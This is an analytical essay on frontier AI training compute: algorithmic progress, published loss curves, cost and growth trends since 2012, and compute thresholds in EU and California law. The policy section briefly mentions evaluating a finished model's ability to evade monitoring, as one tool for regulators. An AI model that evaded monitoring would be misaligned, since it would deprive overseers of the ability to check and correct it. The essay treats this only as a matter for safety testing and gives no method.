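Nesov changed three assumptions. Training at 16 bits instead of 8 halves the computation the same chips can do in a given time. If the chips that serve customers run at about 40% of their capacity instead of 60% to 70%, each token costs more per parameter, so the model must be smaller to be served at the same price. The third change, fewer tokens per parameter, is a different guess about the best ratio for a mixture of experts. The new total would take 25,000 H100s about 85 days at 40% utilisation, which is realistic, but so are many other combinations below 10^26. The disclosure ruled out the earlier estimate for most of the models but didn't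 show which assumption was wrong.

Nesov also guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make it one of the exceptions to "most".

### What algorithmic progress means

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers achieve it with better network designs, data and training methods. For example, DeepMind used the same compute for Chinchilla as for Gopher but got a much better model, mainly by training a smaller model on more tokens.

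If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

Take a capability that required 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024:

| Date | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| End of 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| End of 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

A developer can use the gain to make a cheaper model or a better one. Anthropic evidently used much of it to make better models, since most of its releases stayed under 10^26 operations while their capabilities grew.

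*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates that put algorithmic progress near threefold a year. Using data up to 2023, Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold.

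*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, halving every four and a half months. It combines many tests into a single scale of capability, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Its estimate probably differs from Epoch AI's older one partly because the two studies measured different things. The older estimate used the error in predicting text, which reflects only pretraining, while benchmark scores also rise when developers improve reinforcement learning.

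No single rate can be right for every size of model, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Someone who tests it on small models would call it a minor gain. If developers keep increasing the size of their runs, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from scale.

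### Why catch-up rates can be far higher

Much higher rates appear when analysts look at how quickly a later developer matches an earlier model with less compute. The yearly rate is the ratio of the two totals raised to the power of 12 ÷ the number of months between releases. DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test, because its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is well documented and it did at least about as well as these three models:

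| Earlier model | FLOP | Months before V3 | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 21 | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 (estimate) | 7 | 66-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 | 350-fold |

The method gives anything from 3 to 350 for the same model, so it is not measuring a single quantity. Most of the distortion comes from comparing models released only a short time apart, which turns a one-off difference between two companies into a yearly trend. For example, DeepSeek's elevenfold saving over the Llama model Meta had released five months earlier does not reflect five months of progress, because mixtures of experts were already years old and Meta had chosen a dense model. The GPT-4o row has a further weakness, since Epoch AI inferred that model's compute from its benchmark scores.

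Followers also get help that their compute totals don't include. They can read published methods, train on other models' output, as DeepSeek did with V3, and aim at existing tests. But V3 was better than GPT-4, so if the GPT-4 estimate is right, 2.9 is a minimum for that pair. Catch-up rates show how soon rivals can match a model with less compute, which matters for regulation, but they are a poor measure of how fast frontier developers' own methods improve.

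### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's post, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

The loss here is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perfect model would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the right token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

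Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the increase is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

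Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without better algorithms would take about 37 times as much compute. This is only a rough estimate because the exponent comes from web text, while OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A drop this steep in one year suggests that OpenAI improved its methods or data as well as using more compute, but these causes can't be separated from the available record. For example, a larger share of code in the training data would lower the loss on code without making training more efficient in general.

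*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other reasons for caution. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the early progress and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is only an artefact.

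Pretraining loss also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Radar Digital reports a similar pattern for Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5.

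### Compute for research

Compute remains important even when final training runs are cheaper. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Researchers have to test ideas to find better algorithms, and they run those tests on the same chips as the final model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

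software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by AI. Quadrupling compute without adding labour would make progress 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as fast. METR had estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that accounting for those chips brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the result does not depend on this exact equation.

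A company with 32,500 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Without Anthropic's methods, it would not get a model as good as Claude from that computation, and it would need many more chips to find those methods itself. Anthropic keeps this advantage only while its methods stay private.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded this threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out.

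California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, a 2025 state law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their general approach to catastrophic risks.

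By this definition, most of the Claude models of 2026 are not frontier models. Anthropic would still have to publish its general approach if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, but the law would not require a report on each of the others, however capable they are. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

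Anthropic has proposed a starting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $19 million at the October 2026 rate, so few small companies would reach it by accident. The threshold would cover Claude models that took "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, as long as they took at least 10^25. It might still miss some strong competitors, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under the threshold, though the compute for its later training could push it over.

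The AI Act's count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes Epoch AI's figures as pretraining plus fine-tuning. A model this close to 10^25 operations could therefore be above the threshold for a regulator and below it in Epoch AI's database.

As algorithms improve, models below any fixed compute threshold also become more capable. The EU agreed on its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP then takes 3.7 × 10^23 now, which costs about $700,000. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year, it costs less than $100,000. These figures may overstate the change, since some of the new methods save less compute in small training runs, but a law meant to cover a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering its threshold.

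This also affects proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN fears that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or already are. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods cut the compute needed to a third, repeating it would still take 10^26.

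Pachocki proposed instead that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but point out that developers could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit is lifted. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

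Anthropic prefers a combination of measures, including tests of the finished model's capabilities and of its ability to evade monitoring. Such tests are closer to what regulators care about, but developers can run them only once a model exists. Developers know the approximate compute before training begins and can calculate it from records they already keep. An outsider can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run. Regulators can therefore use compute as a first filter to decide whose models to look at, then use tests to decide which of those models need stricter rules.

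A compute threshold needs some way to catch capable models that fall below it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, even if training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

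## How fast training compute has grown since 2012

Between 2012 and 2025, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew about a billionfold, or roughly fivefold a year. Developers achieved most of this growth by spending more to run more chips for longer. Measured rates range from under threefold to twelvefold a year, depending on which models and starting dates analysts choose. It is unclear whether the pace has held since mid-2025.

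### AlexNet and the first GANs

The series usually starts with AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto that recognises objects in photographs. In 2012 it beat earlier methods by a wide margin in a competition based on ImageNet. It trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis also known as "AI and Compute", estimated the operations in two ways:

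- From the network: 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 = 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP
- From the hardware: 2 GPUs × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 trillion FLOP/s × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI rounds the first result to 4.7 × 10^17, also the figure in Epoch AI's database. An H100 at 40% utilisation would take 20 minutes to do this much computation, at a cost of about 90 cents.

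AlexNet only classifies pictures. The best-known early method for generating them is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which researchers at the University of Montreal presented in June 2014. A GAN consists of a generator network, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator network, which classifies pictures as real or generated. As the discriminator becomes more accurate during training, the generator also improves at producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

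The compute used to train the first GANs is uncertain. OpenAI puts it below 0.006 petaflop/s-days, or 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same number in its series of notable models, but as an estimate instead of an upper limit. The variational autoencoder of December 2013, another generative method, took less than 4.8 × 10^14 FLOP by OpenAI's estimate, which an H100 could do in about a second.

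### The series up to 2026

Here are these early systems together with the runs from earlier sections:

| Model | Date | FLOP | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2 GTX 580 | Two methods agree |
| First GANs | June 2014 | under 5.2 × 10^17 | unknown | Upper limit |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | V100, perhaps 10,000 | Published total |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6,144 TPU v4 | Published size and tokens |
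| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | 4 × 10^21 to 10^22 | 256 A100 | Count from published details |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | A100 | Speculative estimate |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | TPU v4, several pods | Low-precision estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16,384 H100 | Published total |
| Movie Gen | October 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | up to 6,144 H100 | Count from published details |
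| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800 | Published size and tokens |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 100,000 H100 | Estimate from the cluster |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | up to 200,000 H100 | Estimate from public remarks |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | under 10^26 | unknown | Developer's statement |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | unknown | Outside estimate |

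For two models whose releases are t years apart, the yearly growth factor is (C₂ ÷ C₁)^(1/t). The result depends heavily on the pair:

| From | To | Years | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Grok 4 | 12.8 | 1.1 billion | 5.1-fold |
| First GANs | Movie Gen | 10.3 | at least 5.8 million | at least 4.5-fold |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 5.1 | 1,600 | 4.2-fold |
| GPT-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 3,000 | 3.6-fold |
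| GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 1.7-fold |

Growth measured from GPT-3 looks slow because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released three months earlier, took 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a twentieth as much. From Turing-NLG to Grok 4, training compute grew 6.8-fold a year.

### Published growth rates

Analysts reduce this problem by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute for many models. They often report the result as a doubling time. A doubling time of T months means that compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

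| Analysis | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 12-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 of regular scale | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 of large scale | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | Top 10 at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
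| Epoch AI, list of notable models | 428 | 2010 to September 2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, current dashboard | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with the progress of computer chips, and after that it doubled about every six months. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their trends 1,000 times on random samples of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They treated the largest models since 2015 as a separate group with a slower trend, but they picked out that group by eye and chose a formal threshold afterwards. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

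In its 2024 study, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at their release. Their compute growth averaged 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The compute used for language models as a whole grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest game-playing and vision systems. The largest language models caught up around 2020, and their growth then slowed to about fivefold a year.

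The study also tested whether such rates could have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10^25 by Gemini Ultra's. Epoch AI's estimates for both models fall within these ranges. This is mild support for the rates, since they came partly from data that included those models. The data available before GPT-3 were consistent with growth of anywhere from three- to sevenfold a year.

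The best single figure for the years up to 2025 is fivefold growth since 2020, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Epoch AI puts the 90% range at four- to sixfold.

### Why doubling every 3.4 months did not last

The growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018 depended partly on a few unusual systems. The largest was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which works out to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 200 times less. The two organizations may have counted the self-play games differently, since generating those games took most of the compute. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew 4.2-fold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero instead of 12-fold.

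Other high points in the 2018 data are also hard to compare with a normal training run. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI multiplied the GPU time of a research version by 32 to allow for the production model's larger dataset. For a method called neural architecture search, it added up the compute used to train 12,800 separate networks.

Sevilla and colleagues found nearly the same growth rate as OpenAI when they limited their data to the same years. Compute doubled every 3.7 months across all 31 models, and every 4.5 months when they excluded the seven largest. They concluded that OpenAI had mixed two groups of models, and that the arrival of very expensive projects such as AlphaGo had made the trend look steeper.

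Some of the early growth was real, and it was fast because training runs started out small. According to OpenAI, most results up to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the large ones of the next two years used 10 to 100. A laboratory could multiply its compute by ten with hardware it already had or could easily afford. Epoch AI suggests that this easy growth ended at around 10^22 FLOP, when developers began to need large dedicated clusters, though it is not confident in this explanation. A chip shortage in 2020 added to the difficulty. Sevilla and colleagues cite a survey of German and Austrian prices in 2021 that found GPUs selling for up to three times the recommended price.

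The trend would have become unaffordable in any case. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet onwards, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP, 35,000 times as much as Grok 4. At 40% utilisation and the October 2026 price of an H100-hour, that run would cost $33 trillion, about as much as the United States produces in a year. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that cost would eventually limit growth, but thought the trend could continue for several more years.

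### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A run's compute is the number of chips times the length of the run times the speed of each chip, so growth in compute is the product of growth in these three. Epoch AI measured each of them for the ten largest models at any time since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
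| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The shares are calculated from the factors' logarithms because the factors multiply. The product of the factors is 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 = 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured for compute directly. The main reason is missing data, since developers often disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation also rose by about 10% a year among the 22 models with data, and including it would raise the product from 3.6 to 4.0.

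Two models with unusually good data show how the factors combine. Llama 3.1 405B took 121 times as much compute as GPT-3:

| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 (assumed) | 16,384 | 1.6 |
| Days | 14.8 (derived) | 78 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 989 | 7.9 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 35% | 1.8 |

Here faster chips contributed the most and additional chips the least, which is the opposite of the general trend. But OpenAI never confirmed how many GPUs it used to train GPT-3. If it used 5,000 GPUs for twice as long, the first two ratios become 3.3 and 2.6. Only their product, the 8.7-fold increase in GPU-hours, is well established.

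The performance of AI clusters has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the ten fastest at any time grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Chip speed grew faster in this dataset than in Epoch AI's analysis of models, probably because the fastest clusters contain the newest chips. Training runs have also lengthened 1.5-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives 3.8-fold annual growth, fairly close to the growth in training compute. The sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

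### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1. Using cloud prices, they found 2.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI now gives 3.5-fold growth a year on its dashboard.

The cost of training rises more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more operations over time. According to the dashboard, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost gives 5.2, which is close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in compute came from higher spending and a quarter from better performance per dollar. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

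The older figure fits less well. If cost grew 2.4-fold a year and compute per dollar about 1.4-fold, training compute should have grown 3.4-fold a year, but for the frontier models it grew 4.2-fold. Rising utilisation explains part of the gap, and cost growth at the upper end of its range would close it.

The two cost rates cover different periods, and the rate for the largest models may lie between them. The amortised cost rose from about $2.6 million for GPT-3 to about $490 million for Grok 4, or 2.8-fold a year. The supercomputer data point to a similar rate. Pilz and colleagues found that the purchase price of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year. If training runs also get 1.5 times longer each year, the cost of a run grows 2.9-fold a year.

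### How reliable the record is

Epoch AI's error grades, which run from a factor of 3 for "confident" estimates to 30 for "speculative" ones, matter less over long periods than over short ones. If the figure for the later model is wrong by a factor k, the growth rate over t years is wrong by a factor of k^(1/t):

| Pair | Growth per year | If the later figure is off by 3 | If it is off by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
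| AlexNet to Grok 4 | 5.1-fold | 4.7 to 5.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2-fold | 3.4 to 5.2 | 2.2 to 8.2 |
| Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.7-fold | 0.7 to 4.3 | 0.1 to 30 |

The long-run rate therefore holds even if the estimates for recent models are very poor. We can learn almost nothing from the last row about growth in the past year or so.

Some of Epoch AI's estimates differ a lot between its publications. Its list of notable models gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while its table of compute-intensive models gives 6.4 × 10^25. For Grok 3, the list gives 3.5 × 10^26 and the table gives 4.6 × 10^26. The list gives 1.6 × 10^24 for Movie Gen, about half the figure calculated from Meta's published details, but Epoch AI elsewhere estimated it at slightly under 10^25.

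Fitting a line to many models averages out random errors, but not errors that all go in the same direction. Most early figures in the record come from published details, while many recent ones are outside estimates. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's compute have typically been too high. If recent estimates for other developers' models are also too high, the fitted line is too steep. For example, if the estimate at the end of a five-year period is double the true figure, real growth of 4.4 times a year looks like 5 times a year.

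Selecting the largest models by estimated compute can add to this bias, because the selection will tend to include models whose estimates are too high. The problem gets worse as developers disclose less. Epoch AI reports that it makes little difference whether the top five, ten or 15 models are used, but that comparison cannot detect errors in the estimates themselves.

Only 44 of the 70 notable models released in 2023 with a new training run had a known or estimated training compute, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Coverage of the most capable models has since become worse. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

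### Has growth slowed since 2025?

The highest estimate of training compute rose from 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 to 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra in 14 months. If it had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached 3.3 × 10^27. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. This suggests that the compute of released models has grown more slowly since mid-2025.

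But pauses of this length have happened before. In Epoch AI's list, no model passed GPT-3 for over 14 months, and the first that did, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, took only 1.2 times as much compute. A month later, a Google model reached 2 × 10^24 FLOP. After Gemini Ultra in December 2023, another 14 months passed before Grok 3 set a new record with about nine times as much compute. Developers can only make such jumps when a new generation of clusters is ready, and sites several times larger than the one used to train Grok 4 have opened since.

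The rise of reinforcement learning makes the recent trend harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train models to reason grew about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute. Growth that fast is possible only while reasoning training uses a small share of the total. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining in six to ten months, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. During those six to ten months, a developer can improve a model a great deal while its total compute only about doubles.

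I would therefore treat fivefold growth as a good description of 2020 to early 2025 and leave the rate since then open.

### Billion-dollar runs and model counts

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The forecast follows from their growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, at which the $40 million cost of training GPT-4 in March 2023 grows to $1 billion by late 2026.

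The forecast looks about right. If GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, repeating the run at 40% utilisation on H100s would cost $1.8 billion at the October 2026 rental price. The forecast was about amortised cost, which is lower. For a company that owns B300s, the formula from the first section gives about $0.8 billion, including electricity. Whether the first billion-dollar run has already happened therefore depends on which kind of cost is counted, and on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

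Forecasts of how many models will pass a given threshold have done less well so far. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest run from trends in investment, chip performance and run length. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one as they had been since 2010. This gave the following numbers of notable models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 | Largest cluster in 2030 |
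|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The median projection was also for ten such models by 2026. Epoch AI's list up to September 2025 contains only three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. If the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is correct, it doesn't belong on the list. Given Kaplan's statement about Claude, the median for the start of 2027 also looks too high, though several models without estimates could have passed the threshold too. The projection did not account for algorithmic progress, which lets developers release better models without passing the threshold.

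Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The second range is easier to believe, because Epoch AI had already found 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and even the upper end requires only a ninefold increase in three and a half years. If frontier training compute keeps growing, any fixed threshold that a handful of models exceed today will eventually be exceeded by hundreds.

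### What could limit further growth

**Run length.** Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth, and they cannot keep getting longer. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a certain date, and that the available chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year but stay fixed once a run has started. A run that starts L years before the deadline then achieves an effective compute proportional to

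L ÷ g^L

The best length for a training run, in years, is 1 ÷ ln g, where g is the combined yearly growth factor for computing power and algorithms. If computing power for frontier runs grows 2.4-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 7.2 and the best length is about six months. A longer run would tie the developer to older chips and methods for too long.

Pretraining for Grok 3 took about four months, which leaves little room for longer runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which frontier runs would reach around 2029 on current trends. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute would slow from 4.8-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster. The slower rate has a wide 90% range of 2.3 to 4.3 because only 19 of the models had a known run length.

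Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading clusters doubled every year. The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If these trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No existing industrial site uses that much power, and Pilz and colleagues consider power the most likely constraint.

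So far, construction is ahead of that trend. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The next big step is smaller, as Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, 2.5 times the capacity of today's largest, Colossus 2. A new gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of what will open by then is already under construction or planned.

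Even the projected 2030 cluster would be too small to sustain fivefold growth a year. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, a nine-month run would use 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 3.3-fold growth a year from Grok 4, while fivefold growth would reach 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP. Developers could close the gap by training across several sites, as Google did with Gemini, or by using lower precision. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's projection, all training runs together would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half the power it expects all AI data centres to have. Epoch AI had already cut the investment in that scenario from $300 billion to $200 billion because the first version needed too much power.

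By the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training data grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as many tokens each year. A dense model trained with 10^28 FLOP would need about 180 trillion tokens, over five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of public text is unlikely to stop growth before 2030, partly because developers are getting better at training on AI-generated data. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for public text, since the model generates much of its own training text.

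**Chip supply.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

A single training run still uses very little of the world's AI computing capacity. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. In a year at 40% utilisation, they could do 2 × 10^29 FLOP, over 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of capacity will double every year and reach 100% in less than eight years. Runs would hit a limit much earlier, because developers need most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

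Developers can also use a growing share of the world's chips, but only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's capacity tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's capacity and kept growing at those rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as total supply. For supply to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, and that spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.
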